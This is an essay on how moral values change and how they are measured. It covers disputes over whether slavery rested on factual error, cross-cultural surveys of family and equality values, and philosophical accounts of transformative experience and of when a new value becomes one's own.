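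Lincoln therefore differs from a modern American egalitarian about the moral content of equality, even though both apply it to everyone. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's distinction between extending a value to new things and changing the standard by which people judge whether they have achieved it. Abolition extended the right to liberty to people who had been denied it, while equal votes, schools and marriage laws required a higher standard of equality. A person could support extending the right to liberty, as Lincoln did in 1857, without supporting that higher standard.

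### Whether slavery's defenders were wrong only about facts

Continuity would be easiest to defend if slaveholders had been wrong only about facts, like the people in Lewis's example who executed witches. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training who writes about human values, has defended something close to this view of slaveholders. He thinks nearly everyone in history would agree that it would be better for a person not to be a slave if that person would benefit from freedom and society would lose nothing. He argues that most defences of slavery rested on the claim either that some people were better off as slaves or that slavery benefited some important group enough to be worthwhile. The first claim, he argues, was almost always a factual error, and usually a self-serving one.

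Armstrong contrasts the end of slavery with changes in how people value extended family and honour. People in the past might be horrified to learn that we rarely see our second cousins and gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. They might also think us spineless for leaving the defence of our honour to the courts. Armstrong sees no reason to think that these changes are improvements, and suspects that such values just drift. He thinks the end of slavery is different because it gave people benefits that anyone who knew the facts would recognise as benefits.

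His question leaves out most of what people were arguing about. An owner always loses something by freeing a slave, and slaveholders thought this loss mattered more than the slave's freedom. That isn't a factual error, because a planter could know exactly how much his slaves suffered and how much he gained, and still give his own gain more weight. Anyone who knew the facts would agree that freedom benefited the slave, but they might not agree that this was reason enough to grant it.

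The computer scientist Wei Dai made a similar objection in reply to Armstrong. Dai argued that if there are no moral truths apart from what people value, then slave owners valued their own welfare above that of slaves, and racists valued their own race above others. He saw no reason to treat closeness to one's family as a value held for its own sake but these preferences as mistakes. Armstrong answered that people who value close families want other families to be close too, and that slavery has no equivalent. That does distinguish loving one's family from exploiting a stranger, but people can also value hierarchy in general. Poor people presumably sang the popular 1848 hymn in which God gives the rich man his place in a castle and the poor man his place at the gate.

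Dai's evidence came from the campaign for secession. Harris, a Mississippian, said his state would rather see all its white people die on "one common funeral pyre" than accept equality with black people. Hale, another secessionist, asked what Southerner could think without horror of his children associating with free black people as equals. Secessionists told white men who owned no slaves that their colour was "a title of nobility", which abolition would take away. Armstrong conceded that people could come to value racism for its own sake, even if it began as an excuse for profit.

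These men were trying to start a rebellion, and they probably exaggerated. But they chose appeals they expected to work, including on people who owned no slaves. Nobility is also worth having only if others lack it. A poor white man who discovered that his black neighbour was as intelligent as he was would have had more reason to worry about his rank.

Douglass argued in 1852 that slaveholders already knew that slaves were people. In Virginia, he said, 72 crimes carried the death penalty for a black person, but only two did for a white person. Legislators don't threaten animals with death, so they must have regarded slaves as responsible human beings. Southern states also made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which would have been pointless if slaves could not learn. An owner who accepted all this could hardly claim not to know that slaves were people, though he could still believe that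 they were less intelligent than he was, or better off under a master. Douglass added that every man knows slavery is wrong for himself.

Some opponents of slavery shared its defenders' false beliefs about race. Jefferson suspected that black people were less capable of reasoning than white people. But in a letter of 1809 he wrote that their rights did not depend on their talents, because Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him anyone's master. Lincoln also left open whether black people were his intellectual equals, but thought they had a right to what they earned either way. If Stephens and Lincoln could share a belief about black people's abilities and still disagree about slavery, that belief alone cannot explain their disagreement. Lincoln may have played down his view of black people's abilities to please white voters in Illinois, which would weaken this evidence, but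 Jefferson was writing a private letter.

The laws also suggest that slavery rested on more than a mistake about black people's abilities. Taney emphasised that colonial marriage laws made no distinction between free black people and slaves. A law based on the belief that most black people could not manage their own lives would have made some exception for those who plainly could. Many defenders of slavery were probably mistaken about the facts, and many would probably have kept defending it even if corrected. Abolition continued Jefferson's value, but it defeated the values of those who would have persisted.

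### Who the story of widening scope leaves out

Abolition is a standard example for the claim that moral concern widens over time. The historian W. E. H. Lecky described concern as growing from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and finally to animals. The philosopher Peter Singer quoted him at the start of *The Expanding Circle*. If this were a general law, it would support the idea that the equality promised in 1776 was always going to include everyone.

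In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen objects that people who describe an expanding moral circle assume their conclusion. They leave out the gods, ancestors and others who have lost standing, so by their count the circle can only grow. Branwen thinks the dead have lost the most. A rich man could once pay for priests to say masses for his soul for ever, but modern courts often refuse to enforce such permanent arrangements. Europeans also dug up Egyptian mummies and ground them to make brown paint.

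This is a good objection to Lecky's general law, but it is less damaging to Lincoln's argument. The signers made a claim about human beings and their rights to life and liberty, which did not cover dead ancestors. Someone who stops making offerings to a dead grandfather therefore does not narrow the group of people considered equal. Lincoln also did not need to show a historical trend, because he argued from what the signers had written.

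White Americans had celebrated equality every July for eighty years, but Lincoln thought the country was moving away from it in his own time. Since the founding, he said, New Jersey and North Carolina had taken the vote away from free black men and New York had restricted it. As far as he knew, no newer state had granted it, although the number of states had more than doubled. Many states had also made it much harder for owners to free their slaves.

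The moral circle has arguably narrowed again for prisoners. The Thirteenth Amendment allows slavery or forced labour as a punishment for crime. *The Narrowing Circle* cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. Even if convicts forfeit their liberty, as defenders of prisons can argue and the founders believed, no court sentenced these people to be abused. A country that took Lincoln's maxim seriously would have to ask why it happened to so many of them.

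## What surveys measure when they find that everyone values family

Taney, Lincoln and Stephens each explained in public what they took equality to mean. Most people never have to do this for any of their values, so psychologists who want to compare values across countries rely on questionnaires. The answers about family are nearly unanimous. The World Values Survey asks people how important six parts of life are to them: family, friends, leisure, politics, work and religion. *Family First* (Krys, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) reports that family ranked highest in each of more than 60 countries. But the survey records the same answer whether a respondent who ticks the highest box is thinking of a child's school fees or a father's funeral.

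### How the questionnaires ask

In 1973, the American psychologist Milton Rokeach published the model for most later value surveys. His questionnaire has two lists of 18 values, and respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Each value is a word or two with a short explanation, such as family security ("taking care of loved ones") and equality ("brotherhood, equal opportunity for all").

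Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, extended the list to 56 values and asked people to rate each one from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance) instead of ranking them. His version defines family security as "safety for loved ones". The change of wording matters because a son who pays for a good nursing home has made his mother safe, but Chinese families disagree about whether he is taking care of her.

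Schwartz sorted the values into ten types and arranged them in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Ratings from more than 80 countries fit this arrangement well. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) summarises evidence that people in more than 50 countries, on average, give the highest ratings to benevolence, universalism (which includes equality) and self-direction, and the lowest to power and tradition. A person's country accounts for only 2 to 12% of the variation between individuals.

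Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, measures this kind of agreement as the overlap between two groups' answers. Suppose the answers in two countries form bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread.) The overlap is then 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a point. If *d* is 0.5, which psychologists call a medium difference, the overlap is 80%. If *d* is 0.8, which they call a large difference, it is still 69%. Hanel compared groups by nation, religion, gender, age, income and education in a survey of about 86,000 people in 60 countries, and found an average overlap of more than 90% on values, trust and moral attitudes.

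These figures are evidence against the idea that foreigners have alien values. They overstate the agreement a little, because careless or moody answers add to the measured differences between individuals, which makes the differences between countries look smaller by comparison. The more serious limitation is that the figures compare only ratings. If everyone in the world gave family security a 7, the overlap would be perfect even if people understood the term differently.

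### Equality ranked first and equality ranked last

Duncker held that people who judge an act differently usually understand it differently. Ragsdale, who defended this view, tested the idea on Rokeach's questionnaire in 1985. He had people rank the values and then asked them what each one meant to them. Their interpretations tended to vary with their rankings. In his example, Jane ranks equality first and Joan ranks it last, but they mean very different things by it. If Jane has equal rights in mind and Joan has equal incomes, they may not disagree about equality, since Jane might also rank equal incomes last.

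However, people may also choose an interpretation to suit their ranking. Someone who has just ranked equality last has a motive to describe it as dragging everyone down to the same level. To rule this out, a researcher could give Jane and Joan the same detailed description of equality and ask them to rank it again. If the gap between their rankings closed, Ragsdale would be right about them.

Ragsdale also complains that Rokeach and Schwartz assumed without direct evidence that a value means the same thing to everyone. This is a little unfair to Schwartz, since his circle provides an indirect check. If people in some country who rated equality highly also tended to rate power highly and helpfulness low, that would suggest they understood equality in an unusual way. But the check only covers general words. It can show that people who value equality in two countries also tend to value helpfulness,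 but not who they think should be equal to whom.

Data from Turkey show how much this can matter. Hanel used the fourth round of the European Social Survey, which covered about 56,700 people in 31 countries. One question asked how important it was to respondents that people are treated equally and have equal opportunities. The 2,416 Turkish respondents gave almost the same average answer as everyone else, 2.06 against 2.10 on a six-point scale where 1 is the strongest endorsement. The survey also asked whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The Turkish average was 2.20 and the average elsewhere was 3.61, on a five-point scale where 1 is strong agreement. By the formula above, the two groups' answers overlap by about 98% on equality in general but only about 54% on equality in hiring. Turkish respondents were also more likely to agree that a woman should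 be prepared to cut down on paid work for the sake of her family.

Hanel adds that Turks who cared more about equality were slightly more willing to accept both kinds of unequal treatment (correlations of 0.11 and 0.13). Correlations this weak could arise because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. In the other countries the correlations were −0.06 and −0.01, so caring about equality in general barely predicted attitudes to women there either. The difference in averages is much stronger evidence.

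The nature of this difference is less clear. Some Turkish respondents may limit the scope of equality, applying it among men and among women but not between the two. Others may think women have an equal claim to work but rank a family's need for a breadwinner above that claim. Circumstances could also explain part of the answer, since giving a scarce job to a married man may feed more people where few wives earn money. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask a follow-up question about whether a job should go to a bachelor or to a widow with three children. Respondents who care about feeding families should favour the widow, so those who favour the bachelor must have a different reason.

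### Family security in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom

A value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that people treat as an example of an abstract value. Hanel and colleagues suspected that countries might agree on abstract values but differ in the examples that come to people's minds. In their first study, they asked 630 people to describe situations in which a value mattered, who was involved and what those people did. The participants were 189 students, mostly postgraduates, in João Pessoa, in north-east Brazil; 214 students in Dharwad, in south-west India; and 227 students and staff at Cardiff University in Wales. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, but each person answered for only four, so only about 30 people in each country described any given value.

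The researchers then counted the words in the answers and reread them in context. The table shows the main results for family security from Hanel's thesis, which reports the study in more detail.

| People who mentioned | Brazil (30 people) | India (31 people) | UK (27 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Children | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Support | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Protecting the home from intruders | 7 | 1 | 0 |

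Seven of the 30 Brazilian respondents thought of protection against intruders, such as electric fences or more police on the street, and nobody in Cardiff did. The obvious explanation is that their circumstances differ, since Brazil's murder rate was about 25 times the UK's. A Cardiff family that moved to a dangerous street in João Pessoa might want a fence too. With so few respondents, though, the figures are very rough. The Brazilian share was 23%, but the true share among similar Brazilian students could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

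The published article reports that 16 of the 30 Brazilians gave "supporting parents" as an example of family security. According to the thesis, 16 people mentioned parents, but only five mentioned support. The sample answers include a father taking his son to play in the park and parents being physically present, so many of these students were probably thinking of what parents do for children. A reader who relied on the published label might conclude that Brazilians and Confucians both believe grown children have a duty to support their parents, which the answers do not establish.

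The study found less difference between countries than the researchers had expected. They looked for examples that respondents in one country mentioned at least 50 percentage points more often than respondents in another, and found only two. About 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment, against 3% of Indians, and 57% of Britons connected creativity with art, against 6% of Indians. People within each country gave such varied answers that few examples were typical of any country, and in India no example came from even half of the respondents.

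The researchers conclude that people in different countries mostly give similar examples of their values. This overstates the evidence, because their 50-point threshold is so high that it excludes the 23-point difference over intruders. The Indian results are especially uncertain because the students answered in English, which was not the first language of most of them, and the researchers had trouble understanding many of the answers.

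People also leave out what they take for granted, so a missing example is poor evidence that they reject it. Dharwad's residents have to conserve water every day, but hardly any of the Indian students mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment. Earlier research found that people in Britain often connect equality with race and gender, but the Cardiff participants did not mention black people at all.

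The samples are a further limitation. Most participants were students, the average Brazilian and Indian participant was upper-middle class, and women outnumbered men by at least two to one in Brazil and by four to one in Cardiff. When Brazilians described success, they often mentioned passing the entrance exam for a public-sector job, which pensioners would be unlikely to mention. The students' answers may not represent even their own region. João Pessoa is less than 100 kilometres from Timbaúba, where Scheper-Hughes interviewed mothers on the Alto, and those mothers might have named food or a doctor before an electric fence.

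### Recognising an example and accepting it

The second study tested whether people could recognise examples from abroad. The researchers gave 427 students in João Pessoa and 250 in Cardiff short descriptions of behaviour, such as saving water, and asked which of six values each one promoted, with "don't know" as a further option. The 138 descriptions covered 23 values, with six for each. Some came mainly from Brazilians in the first study, some mainly from Britons, some from both, and the researchers made up the rest. They counted a match as correct only if participants chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer.

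By this standard, the British students matched 110 of 137 descriptions correctly and the Brazilians 94 of 138. Each group correctly matched 37 of the examples that had come mainly from Brazil. Hanel and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups understood the abstract values in much the same way, although different examples had come to mind.

The British matched five of the six descriptions of family security correctly, but the Brazilians matched only two. More Brazilians chose helpfulness than family security for comforting close relatives (37 to 25), and they also slightly preferred helpfulness for keeping watch over children. Perhaps they took "security" more literally, as protection from danger, though most chose family security for providing a stable home.

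One of the article's more surprising results may come from a copying error. The article reports that 84% of Brazilians thought living your own life and not following the crowd promoted self-discipline, while 83% of Britons thought it promoted freedom. The tables in Hanel's thesis show identical Brazilian counts for this description and for "doing all your work".

Both groups matched some descriptions correctly, including the one of electric fences, for which more than 90% of the Brazilians and about 90% of the British chose family security. The task was easy, however, because a person could rule out the other options, which were helpfulness, social justice, ambition, creativity and a world of beauty.

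British students could tell what an electric fence was for, but this did not make them want people close to them to have one. In a later study in the thesis, Hanel asked 250 people in Brazil and Britain how they would feel if someone close to them did or did not do certain things. The Brazilians said they would be happier if the person installed an electric fence than if they did not. The British said they would be less happy and much more nervous.

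To recognise an example of a value, people only need to understand what someone is trying to achieve. If a researcher described a mother binding her daughter's feet so that the girl could marry well, and offered the same six options, most people today would probably choose family security. They would not be agreeing that the mother had a reason to do it, let alone that she ought to. Lu Xun understood that Guo Ju's plan to bury his son was meant as an example of filial piety, and this was why it frightened him.

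Someone accepts an example as binding if they think a person who holds the value has to act that way in those circumstances, and has failed in some way if they don't. To test this, researchers could describe a family that has had three break-ins and can afford a fence but won't buy one. They could then ask people in both countries whether the parents are neglecting their children, and why they think so. If both groups said yes because the children were in danger, they would agree on part of the moral content of family security. Their different feelings about fences would reflect only how safe their streets are.

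### When equal answers hide different values

Even if two countries understand a question in the same way, equal average answers do not guarantee that they hold the value equally strongly. Psychologists study this problem under the name of measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire relates to the thing it measures in the same way in every group. The standard model is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error.

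The value term is how strongly a person really holds the value, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value term rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value term is zero. The error covers everything else that affects a particular answer, such as a misread question, and averages to zero in a large group.

Suppose that two countries rate the importance of family on Schwartz's scale, which goes up to 7.

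| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | 2 | 4 |
| Loading | 1 | 1 |
| Average strength of the value | 4 | 2 |
| Average answer | 2 + 1 × 4 = 6 | 4 + 1 × 2 = 6 |

The average answer is 6 in both countries, but people in A hold the value twice as strongly. The intercept may be higher in B because giving family a low mark is shameful there, or because "important" is translated with a weaker word. A difference in loadings can have the same effect. If B had an intercept of 2 and a loading of 2, its average answer would still be 2 + 2 × 2 = 6.

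A single question can't reveal this problem, so researchers ask several questions about the same value. Suppose they add one about how much people worry when a relative is ill, with an intercept of 1 and a loading of 1 in both countries. A then averages 5 and B averages 3. The two questions give conflicting estimates for B, so at least one of them must work differently in the two countries. With more questions, researchers can often identify which one. But if the fear of seeming heartless raised B's answers to every question by the same amount, the increase would appear in the model as a stronger value.

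Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance. At the configural level, the same questions go together as measures of the same value in every country. At the metric level, the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as voting. At the scalar level, the intercepts are equal as well, and researchers can safely compare averages only at this level.

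Value surveys usually reach the first two levels but often fail at the third. In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested the values questions in the European Social Survey across 20 countries. They found configural and metric invariance after merging some of the ten value types because people's answers did not separate them, but they did not find scalar invariance across all the countries. In 2022 Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested a newer questionnaire, which distinguishes 19 values, on more than 53,000 people in 49 cultural groups. Almost all of the values reached the configural and metric levels. Some researchers now use methods that tolerate small differences in intercepts. These methods let them compare averages in more cases, but the results depend on how much difference they tolerate.

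These results support comparisons of how values relate to one another more strongly than claims that two countries value security equally. They are also only indirectly about family, because Schwartz's original survey uses family security as one of several items that measure security in general, along with national security and social order.

Invariance does not establish shared moral content either. People in two countries could answer five general questions about caring for parents in the same pattern, even if only people in one country think that care means living under the same roof. The questionnaire could pass every statistical test because none of its questions is about where parents should live.

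### Family happiness and personal happiness

Researchers can learn more from a survey that asks about two things that might compete. Krys and colleagues compared how much people idealise their family's happiness and their own. Between 2017 and 2019 they collected answers from 12,819 people in 49 countries. Respondents had an average age of 25, and on average 83% were students.

Participants read statements such as "You are satisfied with your life" and said how much an ideal or perfect person would agree with them. They then did the same for statements about their family. One set of statements covered satisfaction with life, and another covered happiness in harmony with other people. For each set, the researchers subtracted the score for personal happiness from the score for family happiness. Subtracting removes one of the problems in the model above, because the excess cancels out if people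 in a country give high marks to everything. It does not help if they give high marks only to statements about family, for fear of seeming selfish.

Family happiness scored higher than individual happiness in 98% of the countries, but the average difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant in about three-quarters of the countries, and differences between countries accounted for less than 2% of the variation. In China, the average score for satisfaction with life was 6.49 for the individual and 6.93 for the family. In Colombia, the scores were almost the same, 6.42 and 6.44.

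Krys and colleagues found that the preference for family seemed to be related to how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. It was strongest in Confucian Asia, where this is relatively hard, and much weaker in Latin America, where it is easier. A person who can't easily leave an unhappy family has more reason to want it to be happy. However, data on how freely people can change relationships were available for only 22 of the 49 countries. The study found no tendency for the preference to be strongest in collectivist countries, where people are supposed to put the group before the individual, though many psychologists would expect one.

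The study is good evidence that young, educated people in many countries think a happy family is at least as important to an ideal life as personal happiness. It is weaker evidence of how they rank family against other values, because nobody had to give anything up. A student can believe that an ideal person has a very happy family and still take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. The questions also treat the family as a unit, although its members' interests can conflict. Guo Ju and Arfeq could both have said that family happiness came first, but they made opposite choices between the old and the young.

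### What words for love can and cannot show

Some researchers study people's feelings about words instead of asking about their values. Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*, analysed surviving results from a project that the psychologist Charles Osgood had led about 50 years earlier. Most of the project's data had disappeared. In each of 17 cultures, groups of 40 teenage boys had rated 620 concepts from −3 to +3 on how good, how powerful and how lively they seemed.

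For most concepts, the typical distance between two cultures was just over one point, about the difference between "slightly good" and "quite good". Feelings about wine differed far more, with Germany and Malaysia five points apart. Feelings about "mother" and "child" varied moderately between cultures, but the gap between those concepts and others such as "enemy" was larger. The ratings are old and came only from boys. They suggest that boys in very different societies felt much the same about mothers, but those boys could still have disagreed completely about what a grown son owes his mother.

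The words themselves may also contain evidence of which concepts people connect. *From Text to Thought* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2021) describes a method based on colexification, the use of one word for two concepts. English uses "funny" for both "humorous" and "odd", and Russian uses *ruka* for both "arm" and "hand". Speakers tend to combine concepts that seem similar to them, so if many languages use one word for the same two concepts, people have probably often seen a connection between them.

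In 2019 Jackson and several of the same researchers applied this method to emotion words in nearly 2,500 languages from 20 language families. Across families, languages were more likely to use one word for emotions that were similarly pleasant or similarly arousing. But the families differed considerably in which emotions they combined. Some Austronesian languages, for example, use one word for love and pity. Samoan *alofa* and Hawaiian *aloha* both cover love and compassion, whereas in English, pity doesn't usually imply love.

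This may mean that Samoans traditionally thought of love partly as a response to another person's need. If so, it would be a clue to why they thought people should act lovingly, and such reasons are part of moral content. But it is only a clue, because people can distinguish between things they call by the same word. Russians can easily tell an arm from a hand, and Samoans can presumably tell a wife they love from a stranger they pity. English speakers use "love" for both their children and chocolate without thinking they have duties to both.

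Related languages also do not provide independent evidence. *Alofa* and *aloha* descend from the same older Polynesian word, so the connection between love and pity may have arisen once and been passed down to both. Jackson and colleagues warn about the same problem in comparisons between countries. Researchers often treat Spain and Italy as separate cases, although they share much of their history and about 80% of their vocabulary. Languages and cultures do not match one to one either, since many cultures can share a language and people in one culture can speak several.

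Translation also raises a problem, because a word's associations depend on how a person learned it. In *Understanding Love in the L1 and the Additional Language*, Agustín Llach (2025) gave 66 teenagers in Spain two minutes to write down everything that came to mind for the English word "love", and then for the Spanish *amor*. Half of them spoke Arabic at home, but both groups wrote far more in Spanish. Their English answers included stock symbols of romance such as "heart", "flower" and "red". They had learned English at school and did not speak it very well. A researcher who surveyed them about love in English might mistake associations they had learned from textbooks for their own idea of love.

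The duty a word names can also change while the word stays the same. Chinese speakers have used *xiao* for more than two thousand years. In that time, the duty has stopped including three years of mourning and has come to include daughters' equal responsibility for their own parents. A dictionary can't show when either change happened. To find out what *xiao* or *alofa* requires, researchers have to ask the people who use the word which sons and daughters have fallen short of it, and why.

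## Becoming a parent, and when a new value counts as one's own

People whose own values change can often say roughly when it happened, whereas a dictionary can't show when the duties of *xiao* changed. Suppose a woman named Anne has never wanted children. She likes her work and her quiet weekends, and she thinks a baby would make her miserable. She has one anyway, and within a year she values the child above almost everything. Her name comes from a character in an article by the American philosopher L. A. Paul who also expects motherhood to make her miserable. Lordes, on the Alto, went through a similar change when Zezinho, whom she had once wanted to die, became her favourite.

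Philosophers disagree about whether someone like Anne could have judged the change in advance, and about what makes her love for the child her own value rather than just something that happened to her.

### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts with the usual way of deciding whether to have a child. A couple imagines life with a child and life without one, and chooses whichever seems better. In decision theory's exact version of this procedure, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that people who have never had a child can't do this, because they can't know the values of the outcomes.

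She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she leaves and sees something red, so beforehand she can't know whether it will delight or terrify her. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. She thinks having a first child is another example, and that looking after a niece is too different to show what it's like. On this view, Anne has no reasonable estimate, even a rough one, of how good motherhood would be for her, and neither does a woman who longs for a baby.

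Having a child is often personally transformative too, meaning that it changes what a person most wants. In a footnote, Paul considers a woman for whom life with a child would be bad by her preferences beforehand but good by her preferences afterwards. Knowing the value of every outcome would not be enough for her to decide whether to have a child. Suppose Anne could somehow learn these values, on a scale from 0 to 10.

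| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the values Anne has now | 2 | 8 |
| By the values she would have as a parent | 9 | 3 |

If Anne remains childless and her values stay the same, her life will be worth 8 by her own standards throughout. If she has a child, it will be worth 2 by her old standards and 9 by her new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If Anne gives her present values a weight of *w* and her future values the rest, having a child scores 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*. This is more than 8 only if *w* is less than one-seventh, so under his proposal she should have the child only if she gives very little weight to what she now cares about.

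The calculation doesn't tell her what *w* should be. It also assumes that a 9 from the parent and an 8 from the childless woman measure the same thing. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats Anne's future self like another person whose interests she has to balance against her own.

### Can testimony replace experience?

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015), a reply to Paul, distinguishes knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. In one example, Mary hears about a free funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives people a very rare experience. Thousands of customers have tried it, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would plainly be rational for her to go in. Similarly, people who have never suffered torture have excellent reasons to avoid it.

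Dougherty and colleagues also point out that Paul's argument would apply to far more than parenthood. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to a child. If people can't put a value on having a child, they can't calculate whether to go on the date either.

This reply is convincing, but Anne's evidence is much worse than Mary's. Paul cites surveys in which parents report no greater wellbeing than people without children, and sometimes less. Mixed testimony can still guide a choice, as it would if half the customers had disliked the closet. But the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that an average helps someone only if she knows she isn't an exception. Unlike many of the parents in the surveys, Anne never wanted children. She needs to hear from parents who were as reluctant as she is, but those who regret having a child may not want to say so.

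Elizabeth Harman suggests similar past experience as another source of evidence, since a woman who helped to raise a much younger brother already knows something about being a parent. Paul answers that this woman may already have been transformed. This could be true, but if Paul says the same about everyone who predicts parenthood well, no successful prediction can count against her view. Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, although they might be bad at both.

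Paul also thinks that relying on testimony would make the choice inauthentic. If Anne had a child only because the statistics favoured it, she would be ignoring her own view. Paul proposes that Anne instead ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent is like and who she would become. Villiger reports that few philosophers accept this solution. Paul says that the unknown value of being a parent might outweigh everything else, so it might outweigh the value of discovery too. Curiosity also seems a poor reason to create a child, who has interests of their own.

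Many decision theorists would tell Anne to go by her current preferences, which means not having the child. This advice is clear, but it also implies that a selfish man who now thinks kindness is for fools should avoid any friendship that might make him kinder. Testimony can do a lot to make up for Anne's lack of experience, but it can't settle which of her two sets of values she should use to decide.

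### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks Paul's picture of a single leap leaves out how people usually acquire new values. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she says she wants to explain how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about, a process she calls aspiration.

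Callard's main example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. The best reason to listen to a symphony is that it is beautiful, but the student can't yet hear much of its beauty. If she only wanted an easy grade, she would have no reason to keep listening after the exam. Callard calls the student's actual reason "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she grasps only in part. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard explains that such a person knows her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. She may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a concert, and she needs the bribe less as her ear improves.

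In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) asks whether new values are continuous with old ones. If a student's new love of music follows from what she already valued, she seems to have discovered a consequence of her old values, not created a new one. If it doesn't follow, it seems to come from nowhere, and she can hardly take credit for it. Callard answers that the student's present values don't have to justify the new one. The student looks up to the listener she hopes to become and tries to learn that person's standards. The change is her own work, even though she can't fully explain why it was worthwhile until the end.

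One review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do what they do, only an intellectual respect for it. Most people who come to love music probably began by enjoying some of it, which gave them an ordinary reason to hear more. A greater difficulty is that aspirants can be wrong about whether what they pursue has any value. A recruit to a cult may also believe that he grasps only part of a great truth and must work to see the rest, and his effort may feel just like that of a student learning to love music.

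Callard argues that parenthood is less sudden than Paul suggests, because many people think about it and prepare for it for years. That doesn't describe Anne, who didn't believe she was missing anything. But she could begin to aspire after the birth. Suppose she feels little for the baby at first and thinks she ought to feel more. She sings to it at night partly because she wants to become a mother who would enjoy singing to it. If she succeeds, she will have helped create the value she now has, even though she wasn't seeking it before the birth.

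### Three tests of ownership

A test of whether a value is someone's own should distinguish Anne from a victim of manipulation. Suppose a man called Ben once disliked the idea of having children, as she did. His mother wants a grandchild and secretly pays a surgeon to alter his brain while he sleeps. He wakes up longing for a child, has one, and becomes as devoted a parent as Anne. The philosopher Alfred Mele used a similar example, in which a dean hires brainwashers to give an easy-going professor the values of a more industrious colleague.

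The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed in a 1971 article that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but does not want that desire to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than himself has made him do it. In later work, Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it wholeheartedly. Anne meets this condition. When the child cries at three in the morning, she wants to stay in bed, but she wants her concern for the child to be stronger, and she does not wish to be rid of that concern.

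Ben meets the condition too. Frankfurt accepted this, arguing that a manipulator could give someone a new character that would really be theirs, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. But a change in someone's values also changes the standards they use to judge that change. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire, and his followers, already vampires, assure you that the choice is easy. Their enthusiasm proves little, because becoming vampires may have caused it. The same is true of a mother who endured footbinding as a girl and came to think it was good for her.

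Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a young Russian socialist who expected to inherit land and feared he would lose his ideals. He told his wife that if he did, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He assumed that the older landowner would be happy with his values, and did not want her to take that happiness as evidence that the values were really his.

Other philosophers therefore consider how the value arose. John Christman argued in the 1990s that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, and if they can reflect on this without distortion. Ben would surely have resisted the operation. But Anne might also have resisted if someone had told her that a year of feeding and bathing a baby would make her turn down a promotion. Both may now be glad they changed. If the older Anne and Ben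 apply this test, it is hardly stricter than Frankfurt's. If the younger ones apply it, nobody could ever come to own a value they had once opposed.

One way to improve the test is to ask whether someone would accept the same kind of process if it led to a result they disliked. Anne came to love her daughter by looking after her and getting to know her. She can accept that people come to love one another in this way, even when a friend falls in love with someone Anne can't stand. Ben would hardly accept secret surgery as a way of changing people's minds if the surgeon had instead made him indifferent to his child.

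Even with this improvement, the line between Anne and Ben isn't sharp. Paul notes that new mothers and fathers go through large hormonal changes. If hormones alone produced Anne's devotion, it would have arisen in much the same way as Ben's. Ben also gets to know his child after the operation, and after ten years he may love her mostly for her jokes and her stubbornness. A value that began with manipulation can become a person's own if it comes to depend on things they can see for themselves.

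The remaining test is whether the new value fits what the person already cared about. Suppose Anne had always been loyal to her friends and had once spent months nursing a sick dog. Her devotion to the baby then looks like an extension of that loyalty and care. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen thinks major life choices should build on a person's past efforts and commitments. Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, draws on moral psychology to argue that people consult their central values when they decide whether to endorse a new moral view. If so, people already use something like this test, at least for moral views, though it may not give the right answers.

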